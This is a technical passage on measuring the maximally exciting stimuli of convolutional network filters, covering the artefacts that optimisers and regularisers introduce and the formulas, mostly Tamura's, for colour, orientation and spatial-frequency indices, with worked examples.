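Each step enlarges the copy of the filter in the stimulus but leaves the original noise x₀ unchanged. Rescaling the stimulus shrinks both by the same proportion, so the noise's share falls only as the copy grows. An L2 penalty shrinks the noise directly, multiplying it by 1 − 2ηλ at each step. If that factor is 0.999, 37% of the noise remains after 1,000 steps.

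Either kind of noise can raise the apparent spatial frequency, flatten the orientation tuning and, if it differs between the red, green and blue channels, make a grey pattern measure as coloured. Tamura reports the random starting colours, the filter-mean objective and the image size, but doesn't mention a regulariser, the number of steps or any restarts, so readers can't estimate how much starting noise was left when the measurements began.

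Starting from a uniform grey image removes the leftover noise. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) starts from grey with a pixel value of 140. But the gradient can be zero at a uniform image, which leaves the optimiser with no direction. This happens at mid-grey in the energy model of a complex cell, because the model squares the responses of two filters, and the derivative of a square is zero when the response is zero. Starting from very weak noise is a reasonable compromise.

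For single units, the simplest remedy is to crop the image to the receptive field before measuring it. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) instead makes the unimportant areas transparent. It sums the gradient magnitude at each pixel over the whole run and displays only the regions where the total is large. This helps viewers, but measurements that include the hidden pixels will still include noise.

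### Silent ReLUs and local maxima

A ReLU passes no gradient when its input is negative. If the chosen unit's output is zero for the starting image, the gradient is zero at every pixel and the image never changes. Researchers can avoid this by maximising the response before the last ReLU, or by trying several starting images. Maximising the average over a whole feature map makes the problem less likely, because a few of the map's units will usually respond to noise.

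ReLUs in earlier layers can block the gradient too. The code library visual can use a substitute gradient for every ReLU during the first 16 steps. By then the image will often have enough structure for optimization to continue with the ordinary gradient.

Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, built small functions whose best input is a completely white image, and showed that gradient ascent fails to find it. In one of them, each pixel x runs from −1 (black) to 1 (white) and contributes

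L(x) + L(−0.2x)

Here L is a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.1. A white pixel contributes 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, a black one contributes −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1, and mid-grey contributes nothing. A pixel that starts slightly darker than mid-grey contributes more as it gets darker, so it ends up black even though white would contribute more. If the image starts as random noise, this happens to about half the pixels, and the finished image is the starting noise at maximum contrast.

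ProxyGrad leaves the forward pass unchanged but lets some gradient through inactive ReLUs in the backward pass. In a test on the class outputs of ResNet18, an image classifier, the average response after 500 steps without regularisation was about 330 with ProxyGrad and 300 with ordinary gradient ascent. With a little blur and rotation, the figures were 130 and 100. Ordinary gradient ascent had therefore stopped well short of the best available image. The result does not directly apply to filters in early layers, which have far fewer ReLUs between them and the image.

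ProxyGrad can itself add features to the image. With a very strong leak, the images developed animal faces even for the class "poncho". Linse and colleagues suspect that a dominant part of the network processes faces. The substitute gradient no longer described the chosen output well, and the responses fell.

Erhan and colleagues got consistent results from different starting points, which seems to conflict with the toy functions, but their networks used smooth response functions instead of ReLUs.

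### Penalties and random transformations

Total variation is the sum of the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Penalising it removes noise because noise differs sharply from one pixel to the next. *SALVE* (2025) combines a total-variation penalty with an L2 penalty and random transformations, and VITAL uses the same two penalties.

Fine stripes also have large differences between neighbouring pixels. For stripes of f cycles per pixel at a fixed contrast, the average difference is proportional to sin(πf), so the penalty for vertical stripes at 40 cycles per 224-pixel image is 3.8 times that for stripes at 10 cycles. A filter that responds similarly to both will appear to prefer the coarser ones. If the code adds up horizontal and vertical differences separately, the penalty is also at least 41% higher for diagonal stripes than for vertical stripes of the same frequency,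 which biases the measured orientation towards horizontal or vertical. Squaring the differences nearly removes this orientation bias but strengthens the bias against high frequencies, raising the ratio of 3.8 to about 14.

Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect on frequency. A bilateral filter preserves strong edges because it averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar brightness. *Feature Visualization* describes this filter as only a slight improvement over ordinary blurring, since it still removes some legitimate fine detail.

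With random transformations, the optimiser has to find an image that still excites the filter after a small shift, rotation or change of size. Fine noise usually stops exciting the filter after such changes. *Feature Visualization* shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, with new random values at every step.

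Large random shifts make a single-unit objective act much like a filter-mean objective over a small area. At stride 1, shifting the image by five pixels has the same effect as moving to the unit five pixels away, so a random shift of up to 16 pixels in each direction averages over 33 × 33 positions. The resulting image can't show whether the original unit had a preferred phase, and its pattern may spread well beyond the receptive field.

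Rotation and resizing average over nearby orientations and frequencies in the same way. They hardly affect the image for a filter with a tuning curve much wider than 10 degrees. For a more sharply tuned filter, the optimiser may add a range of orientations so that one always matches, which makes the image look less selective than the filter is.

### Changing the coordinates

Another way to discourage noise is to change how the program stores the image, while keeping the objective the same. In a Fourier parameterisation, the optimiser adjusts the strengths and phases of many stripe patterns that add up to the image. *Feature Visualization* scaled each pattern so that the coordinates had equal energy in natural images, which makes low frequencies easier to change. It also measured how red, green and blue vary together in the training images and changed the colour coordinates to remove the correlation.

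*Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) uses this method with 2,048 steps and adds pixel noise that fades to zero during the run.

A change of coordinates affects the final image because the run stops early. It leaves the possible images and their responses unchanged, but it alters the path the optimisation takes. Suppose the program multiplies each coordinate by 1/f to get the strength of the pattern with spatial frequency f. With plain gradient ascent from a grey start, a linear unit's image then has amplitudes proportional to the filter's amplitude divided by f². The natural-image constraint gives the same image, and in the earlier example this moved the peak from 3 cycles to 1. If the run continued to a true maximum under a pixel bound or an L2 constraint, this bias towards low frequencies would disappear.

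Adam makes the problem worse because, for a linear unit, it moves every coordinate at the same speed, whatever the size of the gradient. Every image then has amplitudes proportional to 1/f, and the filter determines only the phases, so a frequency measurement would be the same for a filter tuned to 2 cycles as for one tuned to 5. Real runs are less extreme, partly because pixel values are limited and partly because random transformations make the gradient change sign repeatedly for patterns that hardly affect the filter's response, which slows those coordinates down. Still, it would be unwise to interpret a preferred frequency from such a run without checking how it changes with the number of steps.

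Colour decorrelation makes brightness easier to change, because brightness varies more than hue in photographs. An image from a short run can therefore look greyer than the filter's tuning justifies.

*Feature Visualization* does not settle whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also steer it towards different local maxima. With all the other regularisers turned off, the new coordinates still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns, which suggested some steering.

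### Fixing the spectrum in advance

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) introduced MACO in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. The method sets the amplitude of each stripe pattern to its average in ImageNet photographs and lets the optimiser change only the phases. They developed it after finding that the 2017 Fourier method produced images with far too much high-frequency energy when applied to a vision transformer, a newer kind of network without stacked convolutions. They did not see this problem in older networks such as VGG, so it isn't a strong reason to use MACO on AlexNet.

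The spectrum of a whole MACO image cannot be used to measure a filter's preferred spatial frequency, because that spectrum is an input to the method and is the same for every filter. An orientation index computed from it is uninformative for the same reason. The phases can concentrate fine detail in one part of the image and coarse detail in another, so a small crop may have a different spectrum, but the fixed total still limits what the crop can contain.

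Fel and colleagues tested their method on the class outputs of one vision transformer, and the more natural images produced much weaker responses. They compared the images with photographs using FID, a score that is lower when two sets of images have more similar features. The full method had an FID of 211 and an average response of 5.1. Removing the transparency mask and random crops raised the FID to 299 and the response to 8.2, and removing the added noise as well raised them to 325 and 11.7. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may sometimes need to depart from the natural spectrum, for instance to reveal that a network relies on a misleading cue.

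### Matching or imitating photographs

In VITAL, Görgün and colleagues collect photographs, or patches of photographs, that strongly excite a unit, and record the activations these produce in earlier layers. They then optimise a new image to produce a similar distribution of activations in those layers, instead of maximising the unit's response.

To compare the distributions, VITAL sorts the values in each channel and compares those of equal rank. Suppose a channel has activations of 0, 0, 1 and 5 at four positions in the reference photographs. An image with the values 5, 0, 1 and 0 matches perfectly, because position doesn't count. An image with 3 at every position has an average squared error of 6.5. This discourages a pattern from repeating across the image when it doesn't do so in photographs.

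Some features in the reference photographs, such as the grass behind an animal, may be irrelevant to the unit. Görgün and colleagues therefore weight the activations by an estimate of how much each contributed to the unit's response. The colours and frequencies of a VITAL image still come partly from the photographs. They reflect typical inputs that excite the unit, and the image is not an MES as this report defines it.

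Generative priors have the same advantage and the same cost. These methods restrict the search with a second network that has learned to produce realistic images. A diffusion model, for example, starts from noise and removes it in stages until a plausible photograph remains. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, guide this process with the activation of a chosen feature. Instead of one best image, they seek a whole distribution of images:

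q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of the image under the natural-image model, s(x) is the feature's activation and β sets the strength of the guidance. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to the natural-image model, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

If natural images followed a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix C, the samples for a linear unit with filter w would be centred on βCw. This is again the filter multiplied by the statistics of photographs, and its preferred frequency would be too low for the same reason as before. Real photographs are not Gaussian, so a diffusion model's bias is harder to calculate and can't be divided out.

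Zhou and colleagues argue that ordinary activation maximisation has the opposite fault, because its extreme images and hand-made regularisers don't represent the natural distribution. The objection is fair if the aim is to explain what a feature means in photographs. When measuring a filter, though, a bias of known form is easier to handle than one learned from millions of images.

Sobotka and colleagues provide evidence that a prior can add details to an image. They used the activity of mouse neurons to reconstruct images the mice had seen, so each reconstruction could be compared with the original. Reconstructions guided by a diffusion model often contained features that were absent from the original. An MES has no original to compare against, so such additions would be much harder to notice.

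### Restarts and the choice of an image

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) shows that a lot can depend on the final step, choosing among the saved images. TRIBE v2 is a network that predicts human brain-scan responses to video. Bladon and Bent generated still images for seven visual regions of the brain, with five random starts of 3,000 steps each. They maximised the predicted response of the chosen region minus the average across the rest of the cortex, because maximising one region's response alone tended to excite many others.

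All five starts gave the same general kind of image for a given region. For the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, every image had facial features. But the image with the clearest face was not the one with the highest predicted response, so the paper recommends choosing a representative image by eye.

Choosing one image from several restarts may be sensible for a figure in a paper. When measuring tuning, however, researchers risk choosing the image that matches their expectations. They can avoid this choice by reporting the measurement and response from every restart. If four images with nearly equal responses have preferred frequencies of 8, 9, 9 and 22 cycles, the spread is more informative than any single value.

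The same experiments show that a high response may be poor evidence of colour tuning. A colour version of the face stimulus reached a response of 0.343, compared with 0.339 in grey, but it also had a pink and teal tint and fine texture over the face. Three colour channels give the optimiser three times as many values to adjust, which here raised the response by about 1%. Anyone measuring colour selectivity from that image would have found a strong colour preference, even though the colour and grey responses were almost the same.

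Resolution also affected the results. In one set of runs, starting with a coarse image and adding detail later raised the ratio of the target's response to the average of the other regions from 3.6 to 13.3. The main experiments used a 64-by-64 Fourier grid throughout. This grid can't represent more than 32 cycles per image along either axis, so the measured preferred frequency can't exceed that limit even if the model responds best to a higher one.

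### What to record

Published settings differ so much that "gradient ascent" alone says little about how someone made an image.

| Recipe | What the optimiser changes | Steps | Optimiser and learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* | Fourier coordinates, decorrelated colours | 2,560 | Adam, 0.05 |
| *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* | Fourier coordinates, grey start | 2,500 | Adam, 0.01 |
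| Fel and colleagues | Phases only | 256 | NAdam (a variant of Adam), 1.0 |
| Linse and colleagues | Pixels | 10 to 2,500 | Gradient scaled to length 1, 25 |

The learning rates are not comparable, because each applies to different coordinates. The rate of 25 is spread over 150,528 pixel values, so it typically changes each value by only 0.06 per step, on a scale from −1 to 1.

A usable record of the stimulus starts with the exact network weights, the layer and filter, and whether the response was taken before or after the ReLU and pooling. *Failure Modes*, a help page for the Lucid visualisation library, warns that stimuli for responses taken just after max pooling often have clumped features. It also lists the wrong range of pixel values as the most common cause of failure. Some networks take values from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255, so using the wrong one can reduce the contrast 255-fold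 without an error message.

The record also needs the objective, the starting image, the coordinates, the constraint and every penalty with its weight. It should give the ranges and order of any random transformations, the optimiser, the learning rate, the number of steps and restarts, and the rule for choosing among the results. It should also include the response to the final image without any random transformation, so that readers can compare runs with different regularisers.

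Random seeds are necessary for reproducing a run but may not be enough. Bladon and Bent found that runs with identical seeds diverged because their graphics processor did not always round 16-bit calculations the same way. The runs still produced the same general kind of image, but with different pixels. Saving the unprocessed images at full numerical precision lets others repeat the measurements even when they can't repeat the run.

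## How are colour, orientation and spatial frequency read off the image?

To compare the MESs of hundreds of filters, a researcher has to reduce each image to a few numbers, which depend on the formulas used as well as on the filters. Most of the formulas below come from two papers by Tamura (2024, 2025). Only two of the formulas in this section have been applied to MESs, and the others describe first-layer weights.

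| Readout | Rule | First-layer weights | MESs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour index | 0.5 − 0.5 × lowest correlation between colour channels | 2024 and 2025 | 2024 |
| Preferred spatial frequency | Ring of the spectrum with the largest summed amplitude | 2024 | 2024 |
| Orientation index | Preferred against orthogonal amplitude | 2024 | No |
| Orientation index from circular variance | Length of an average arrow | 2025 | No |
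| Preferred orientation | Direction of the same arrow | 2025 | No |
| Preferred hue | Hue of one pixel | 2025 | No |

Tamura did not quantify orientation for the MESs because many of them showed no clear orientation selectivity. Any of these rules could apply to an MES, since it is a grid of red, green and blue values like a first-layer filter. But an MES has 224 × 224 pixels instead of 11 × 11, often repeats its pattern, and may contain noise from the optimiser, so a formula that works well on filter weights can fail on it.

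### The colour index

A correlation coefficient, r, is 1 when two sets of values rise and fall together, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exact opposites. Tamura calculates r across all the pixels for each pair of colour channels, takes the lowest of the three values, r_min, and converts it to a scale from 0 to 1:

colour index = 0.5 − 0.5 × r_min

For example, a row of four pixels might have red values of 1, 0, −1 and 0, measured from mid-grey, and the same green values. If the blue values are also the same, every correlation is 1 and the index is 0, as it should be for grey stripes. If the blue values are −1, 0, 1 and 0, the stripes are yellow and blue, r_min is −1 and the index is 1. If the blue values are 0, 1, 0 and −1, a quarter of a cycle out of step with red and green, r_min is 0 and the index is 0.5.

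The red first-layer filter has an index of 0.994, so at least two of its channels are almost exact opposites, with a correlation of −0.988. The colourless striped filter has an index of 0.001.

Correlation does not depend on gain, the strength of the pattern in each channel. If the same stripes appear in red, green and blue with gains of 1, 0.5 and 0.01, every correlation is still 1 and the index is 0. Yet the stripes are visibly coloured, alternating between orange and a greenish blue. If the blue gain is exactly 0, the blue channel has no variance and its correlations are undefined. Tamura assigns an index of 1 to filters with one or two flat channels, on the grounds that they are obviously colour selective. (Filters with no structure in any channel are left out, which removed 11 of 128 in one network.)

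A tiny change in blue can therefore move the index across its whole range. A blue gain of 0.01 gives an index of 0, while gains of 0 and −0.01 both give 1. If the blue channel contains only faint noise unrelated to the stripes, the index is about 0.5. The earlier colour filter, with weights of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.1, has the same problem. If these weights multiply the same spatial pattern, the index is 1, but changing −0.1 to 0.1 reduces it to 0.

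Correlation also removes each channel's average, so an overall tint doesn't count. A deep red image with faint grey stripes scores 0.

Noise pulls every score towards 0.5. Suppose a grey pattern has the same strength in all three channels, and each channel also contains independent noise with q times the pattern's power. The correlation between any two channels is then 1/(1 + q), so

colour index = q / (2(1 + q))

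When the noise is as strong as the pattern, q is 1 and the index rises from 0 to 0.25. The same noise would lower the index of the yellow and blue stripes from 1 to 0.75. An image of pure noise, such as the random starting image, has an index of about 0.5. Tamura used 0.5 as the threshold for counting a first-layer filter as colour selective in 2025.

Noise can distort comparisons of colour selectivity between layers. In the less colourful stream of one 2024 network, the median index was 0.005 for first-layer weights and 0.14 to 0.19 for the MESs of deeper layers. Adding noise with 40 to 60% of the pattern's power to a purely grey pattern would be enough to produce the higher scores. The deeper filters may really be more colour selective, but we can't tell from the index alone.

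### Colour measures that keep the gain

The simplest alternative is to report the colour channels separately. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* (Höfling, Szatko and colleagues, 2024) does this for cells in the mouse retina, which is sensitive to green and ultraviolet light. It reports a signed contrast in each colour for the cells' maximally exciting stimuli. Opposite signs mean that the cell responds best when one colour brightens while the other darkens, and the sizes show how much each colour contributes.

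A single measure can also combine two channels and keep their relative gain. *Asymmetric distribution of color-opponent response types across mouse visual cortex* defines *spectral contrast* as the difference between the green and ultraviolet response amplitudes divided by their sum. The same formula gives 0.98 for the red and blue gains of 1 and 0.01, and it rises smoothly to 1 as the blue gain falls to 0. It complements the correlation because it does not show whether the two channels vary together or in opposition.

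For three channels, *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) measures colour selectivity from the direction in which an image's colours vary. Each pixel is plotted as a point in an opponent colour space, which has one axis for intensity (the grey axis) and two for colour differences such as red against green. The first principal component is the line along which the points spread out most, and the index is the angle between this line and the grey axis, divided by 90 degrees. The paper used a weighted average of the photograph patches that most excited a neuron, but the calculation would also work on an MES.

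If the opponent axes are perpendicular and equally scaled, the stripes with gains of 1, 0.5 and 0.01 lie 39 degrees from the grey axis and score 0.43. Reducing the blue gain to 0 raises the score only to 0.44. Equal, independent noise in the three channels widens the cloud of points but doesn't change its main direction on average. Pure noise has no main direction, however, and a random line has a median score of 0.67. The index should therefore be reported with the share of the total variance along the line.

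### Preferred hue

In 2025 Tamura measured each first-layer filter's preferred hue from one pixel. After rescaling the weights of all 64 filters together to run from 0 to 255, Tamura took the colour channel with the largest total in each filter, found the pixel where that channel was strongest, and converted that pixel's red, green and blue values to a hue.

Suppose a filter has only three pixels:

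| Pixel | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 120 | 90 |
| B | 190 | 60 | 150 |
| C | 150 | 140 | 140 |

Red has the largest total, and pixel A has the most red. Its hue is 60 × (120 − 90) / (200 − 90), or about 16 degrees, which is orange. Changing one of the nine values, the red value of pixel B, from 190 to 201 would make the rule pick B and move the preferred hue by 55 degrees, to 322 degrees, a pinkish magenta.

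First-layer weights usually vary smoothly from pixel to pixel, so neighbouring pixels tend to have similar hues and the rule may work well enough. An MES is harder because noise can determine which pixel is strongest, and many pixels may share the maximum if the optimiser clips pixel values.

Averaging the hue over the whole image, with more weight on strongly coloured pixels, would be more stable. An ordinary average fails for a pattern of orange and blue stripes because the opposite hues cancel. Doubling every hue angle before averaging, then halving the result, avoids this. Hues of 16 and 196 degrees become 32 and 392, which are the same direction, and the halved average gives the line that joins orange and blue on the colour wheel. This doesn't show which end of the line the filter prefers, but an MES is often unreliable on that point.

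A tuning curve shows how broad the hue preference is and whether it has a second peak, which a single hue cannot show. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) builds the curve from stimuli at every whole-number hue, all with full saturation and the same lightness setting.

### The orientation index

For orientation, Tamura used only the colour channel with the largest amplitude and took its two-dimensional Fourier transform. The transform gives a grid of coefficients, one for each combination of horizontal and vertical frequency. Tamura summed the amplitudes within 15 degrees of each of six directions, spaced 30 degrees apart. With A_p as the sum for the preferred direction and A_o as the sum for the direction at right angles to it,

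orientation index = (A_p − A_o) / (A_p + A_o)

If the six sums for directions from 0 to 150 degrees are 10, 6, 3, 2, 3 and 6, the index is (10 − 2) / (10 + 2), or 0.67. The colourless striped filter has an index of 0.770, so its preferred direction has 7.7 times the amplitude of the orthogonal one. For the red filter, with an index of 0.027, the ratio is only 1.06.

Stripes in an image produce peaks in its spectrum along the direction at right angles to the stripes. Vertical stripes vary from left to right, so their peaks lie on the horizontal axis. *Identification of hip fracture patients from radiographs using Fourier analysis*, which measures the direction of the fine structure in bone, therefore adds 90 degrees to the angle found in the spectrum.

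The six wedges also contain different numbers of coefficients. In an 11 × 11 transform, the horizontal and vertical wedges have 18 each. An oblique wedge has 16 or 26, depending on whether it includes the coefficients at exactly 45 degrees to the axes. A filter of pure noise therefore tends to have an oblique preferred orientation. Dividing each sum by the number of coefficients in its wedge removes this bias.

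Noise can also make the index too high, because the largest of several noisy values always counts as the preferred one. Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, simulated a neuron with no orientation selectivity. After ten noisy trials per direction, its index was 0.58 instead of 0. They divided by the preferred response alone. With Tamura's denominator, the same responses would give 0.41, still far too high.

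A large MES has the opposite problem. Suppose vertical stripes fill a 224 × 224 image, with independent noise at each pixel that has one-tenth of the stripes' power. The stripes occupy only two of the 50,176 coefficients, while the noise is spread over all of them. Each noise coefficient is small, but a wedge contains thousands of them, so the orientation index falls to about 0.08 even though a viewer would see clear vertical stripes.

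Squaring the amplitudes before adding them gives strong coefficients much more influence. The index for the same image is then 0.97, and it is still 0.79 when the noise is as powerful as the stripes. Real MES patterns are a less extreme case than a perfect grating, because they are confined to a small patch and so spread over more coefficients. Still, anyone applying the 2024 orientation index to an MES should use power instead of amplitude, or remove the noise first.

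### The circular-variance version

The 2024 index uses two of the six directions. In 2025 Tamura switched to a measure based on circular variance, which uses all of them. We can picture each direction θ as an arrow whose length is its amplitude, A(θ), and whose angle is 2θ. Joining the arrows end to end and dividing the distance from start to finish by their total length gives

L = |Σ A(θ) e^(2iθ)| / Σ A(θ)

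The angle is doubled because stripes look the same after half a turn. Doubling turns directions at right angles into opposite arrows, which cancel if they are equally long. L is therefore 0 when all directions are equally strong and 1 when all the amplitude is in one direction.

For the six sums in the earlier example, the arrows add up to an arrow of length 11, and their separate lengths total 30, so L is 11/30, or 0.37. The circular variance is 1 − L, or 0.63. Under the standard interpretation, given in *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, a circular variance of 0 means that a unit responds to a single orientation, and 1 means that it responds equally to all of them. Researchers who want high values to mean high selectivity report L instead, as in *Functional architecture for speed tuning in primary visual cortex of carnivores*.

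The published version of Tamura's 2025 paper gives the formula OI = 1 − L, which is the circular variance. This formula gives low values for selective filters, but Tamura writes that a larger index reflects stronger selectivity. The reported values match that description. Two filters with clear vertical stripes have indices of 0.842 and 0.853, while two magenta filters that Tamura describes as not orientation selective have indices of 0.038 and 0.216.

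The "1 −" is most likely a mistake in the printed formula, and the reported values are L. The values alone can't prove this, because the 2024 index also runs from 0 for unselective filters to 1 for selective ones. Anyone reproducing the work should compute L and compare it with the reported values or the archived data.

The two indices need different thresholds. The filter in the example scores 0.67 on the 2024 index and 0.37 on L, so only the 2024 score would pass the threshold of 0.5 that Tamura used in 2025. L also falls as tuning gets broader. If the six sums are 10, 6, 0, 0, 0 and 6, the orthogonal amplitude is zero, so the 2024 index is 1, but L is 0.73. Mazurek and colleagues point out that circular variance depends on both how weak the orthogonal response is and how wide the peak is.

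They still recommend L for measuring how selective a neuron is. In simulations of unselective neurons, the peak-based index reached almost 0.5, while L stayed close to 0. L also needed fewer cells to distinguish groups of neurons with true indices of 0.5 and 0.6. Under the noisier of two noise models, it took 43 cells per group, compared with 100 for the peak-based index.

The total arrow also gives the preferred orientation, which is half the arrow's angle. If the six sums are 10, 8, 3, 2, 3 and 4, the largest is at 0 degrees, but the preferred orientation is 8.7 degrees. Tamura could therefore report preferred orientations of 1.24 and 1.69 degrees from sums taken 30 degrees apart.

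### Preferred spatial frequency

In the amplitude spectrum, coefficients with the same spatial frequency lie on a ring around the centre. Tamura summed the amplitudes on each ring, again using one colour channel, and took the frequency of the ring with the largest sum as the preferred frequency. The rings ran from 0 to 5 cycles per filter for first-layer weights and from 0 to 112 cycles per image for MESs.

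A ring of radius f contains roughly 2πf coefficients, so the sums for outer rings include more terms. White noise has the same average amplitude at every frequency, so its sums are largest near the top of the range. If amplitude falls as 1/f, the fall offsets the larger number of coefficients, and the sums are roughly equal. The table shows both cases for an 11 × 11 filter, with each coefficient assigned to the nearest whole frequency.

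| Frequency (cycles per filter) | Coefficients | White noise: sum | White noise: mean | 1/f spectrum: sum | 1/f spectrum: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 6.8 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 5.6 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 1 | 5.3 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 32 | 32 | 1 | 7.9 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 28 | 28 | 1 | 5.5 | 0.19 |

The summed readout gives a preferred frequency of 4 for both spectra only because the ring at that frequency contains the most coefficients. Averaging gives the correct results, which are no preferred frequency for white noise and the lowest frequency for the 1/f spectrum.

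In a 224 × 224 MES, the outer rings of the Fourier spectrum each have about 700 coefficients. If stripes at 41 cycles per image fill the picture, independent noise with about two-thirds of the stripes' power is enough to move the peak of the summed readout to around 111 cycles. With less noise, the peak stays at 41.

Preferred frequency is also hard to measure reliably in images with natural-looking spectra. According to *A toolbox for calculating quantitative image properties in aesthetics research*, the amplitude in natural scenes falls as a power of frequency, with an exponent typically between −0.8 and −1.5. Summing over rings adds 1 to the exponent, so the sums rise slowly with frequency when the original exponent is −0.8 and fall when it is −1.5. Two fairly ordinary images could therefore get preferred frequencies at opposite ends of the scale.

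Published names for these calculations don't always distinguish a ring average from a ring total. *Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020) integrates power over the angle around each ring, which gives 2π times the average at every radius. *Is The Starry Night Turbulent?* (2019) describes an azimuthal average but includes a factor of 2πk, where k is the radius, which makes it a ring total.

Averaging around a ring also has a weakness, because stripes at one orientation fill only a small part of the ring. At 41 cycles per image, the stripes' two strong coefficients are averaged with about 256 others, so a weak blur at low frequency can have a higher mean than the stripes. For an oriented pattern, it is better to find the preferred orientation first and average only the coefficients close to it. The study of hip fractures computes such a profile from coefficients within 5 degrees of the chosen direction.

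Before the transform, it is useful to subtract the image's mean and then apply a Hann window, which fades the image smoothly towards its edges. *PowerSpectR* (de Souza, 2026) describes a program that does this for galaxy images. Subtracting the mean matters because the coefficient at zero frequency is the sum of all the pixel values. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a mid-grey background makes this coefficient as large as the summed amplitude of full-contrast stripes. Tamura includes zero among the possible frequencies and doesn't mention subtracting the mean from an MES. The window is needed because the Fourier transform treats the image as if it repeated in every direction. Where opposite edges don't match, the repetition creates a sharp border, which adds false horizontal and vertical components.

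Taking the median of each ring, as the program does next, would be a mistake here because a striped MES has only a few strong coefficients on its ring, and the median would not reflect them. The program uses the median to reduce the effect of bright compact objects and other local features.

Another option is the average frequency weighted by amplitude, which Höfling and colleagues used to measure how fast their best stimuli flickered. It varies smoothly and uses the whole spectrum. But if an image has equally strong patterns at 5 and 40 cycles, the average is 22.5, a frequency that the image doesn't contain. *CytoSpectre*, a program for measuring structures in cell images, reports the mean, median, mode and standard deviation of the wavelengths, which would make such a case easier to spot.

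Small choices in these calculations can change the results a lot. The aesthetics toolbox includes three published methods for measuring how steeply a spectrum falls. Correlations between the methods were 0.67 to 0.88 on 1,629 paintings, but at least 0.98 on artificial images with random phases. The toolbox's creators recommend sharing code instead of rebuilding a method from a description.

### Converting the units

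To compare a first-layer filter with an MES, we convert the filter's preferred frequency to cycles per image by dividing it by the filter's width and multiplying by the image's width. The example filter's 2 cycles become 41 cycles per image. Without this conversion, a fall in preferred frequency between layers can look like a rise. In the less colourful stream of the 2024 network, the mean preferred frequency in the first layer was 1.91 cycles per filter, or about 39 cycles per image. The medians for deeper MESs were less than half that, at 14 to 15 cycles per image.

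The two measurements also differ in precision. One cycle per filter corresponds to about 20 cycles per image, so the first-layer readout can only be 0, 20, 41, 61, 81 or 102 cycles per image. A preferred frequency of 0 may mean only that the filter is too small to contain a full cycle of its pattern. An MES cropped to a 51-pixel receptive field gives a readout in finer steps of about 4.4 cycles per image. Padding the filter or crop with zeros before the transform smooths the curve but adds no information about the pattern.

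To compare filters with neurons, the researcher also has to convert spatial frequency to cycles per degree of visual angle, as in *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception*. A network has no viewing distance, so the researcher has to choose one. At 57 centimetres, for example, an image 20 centimetres wide covers about 20 degrees, so 41 cycles per image is about 2 cycles per degree.

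### Repeated and curved patterns

The orientation formulas treat the whole image as one pattern, so the spacing of the copies in a filter-mean stimulus can change the result. If identical copies appear every 16 pixels in both directions, the image can contain only spatial frequencies that are multiples of 14 cycles along each axis.

Suppose the strongest component of a single copy is at 30 cycles per image and 20 degrees from the horizontal axis of the spectrum. This is about 28 cycles horizontally and 10 vertically, a combination that the repeated image can't contain. The nearest combination it can contain is 28 and 14, which gives 31 cycles at 27 degrees, so the measured orientation is wrong by 7 degrees even though every copy is correct. Copies in a real MES are less regular, which weakens the effect, but measuring from a single-unit stimulus avoids the error.

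Curves are harder to describe with one angle. In a set of concentric rings, every small patch has a clear orientation, but the image as a whole contains all orientations equally, so both indices are close to 0. A grid of equally strong vertical and horizontal lines also scores 0 on both. An image can therefore have a low orientation index and still contain oriented structure.

A high index does not prove that the stripes are straight either. The edges of a quarter-circle cover 90 degrees of orientation. If their amplitude is spread evenly over that range, there is none at right angles to the strongest wedge, so the 2024 index is 1. L is lower, about 0.6, because it accounts for the spread.

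This may be one reason many of Tamura's MESs showed no clear orientation selectivity, since filters in deeper layers often respond to curves and textures. Measuring orientation locally would separate these cases. The aesthetics toolbox applies 24 oriented Gabor filters, which are small striped patterns that fade outwards, and measures how evenly the image's edges are distributed over orientations. If most patches of an MES have a strong orientation but the image as a whole has none, the pattern is curved or contains several orientations. *Glyph norming*, a study of letter shapes, combines a similar measure of edge orientations with a count of the prominent peaks in the spectrum's orientation profile. Angular shapes tend to have more of these peaks than rounded ones.

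For a single-unit MES that looks like a striped patch, a researcher can fit a Gabor function directly:

g(u, v) = a × exp(−u²/2σ_u² − v²/2σ_v²) × cos(2πfu + φ)

Here u runs across the stripes and v along them, both measured from the centre of the patch. The fit adjusts the centre and orientation of these axes, together with the frequency f, the phase φ, the widths σ_u and σ_v and the strength a. A separate strength for each colour channel would preserve the gains and signs that the colour index loses. The fit can also exclude noise outside the patch, which a whole-image spectrum includes.

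A fitting program will return an orientation for any image, even one with no stripes, so the share of the image's variance that the fit explains should appear next to the parameters. The program can also stop at a poor solution. Mazurek and colleagues found that unconstrained Gaussian fits to tuning curves often went wrong, so it is worth starting from several initial values. Some best stimuli need a different function. Höfling and colleagues used the difference between two Gaussians to describe theirs as a central spot with a surround, and analysed 1,613 of 1,947 cells this way.

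## What has the method shown about filters in trained networks?

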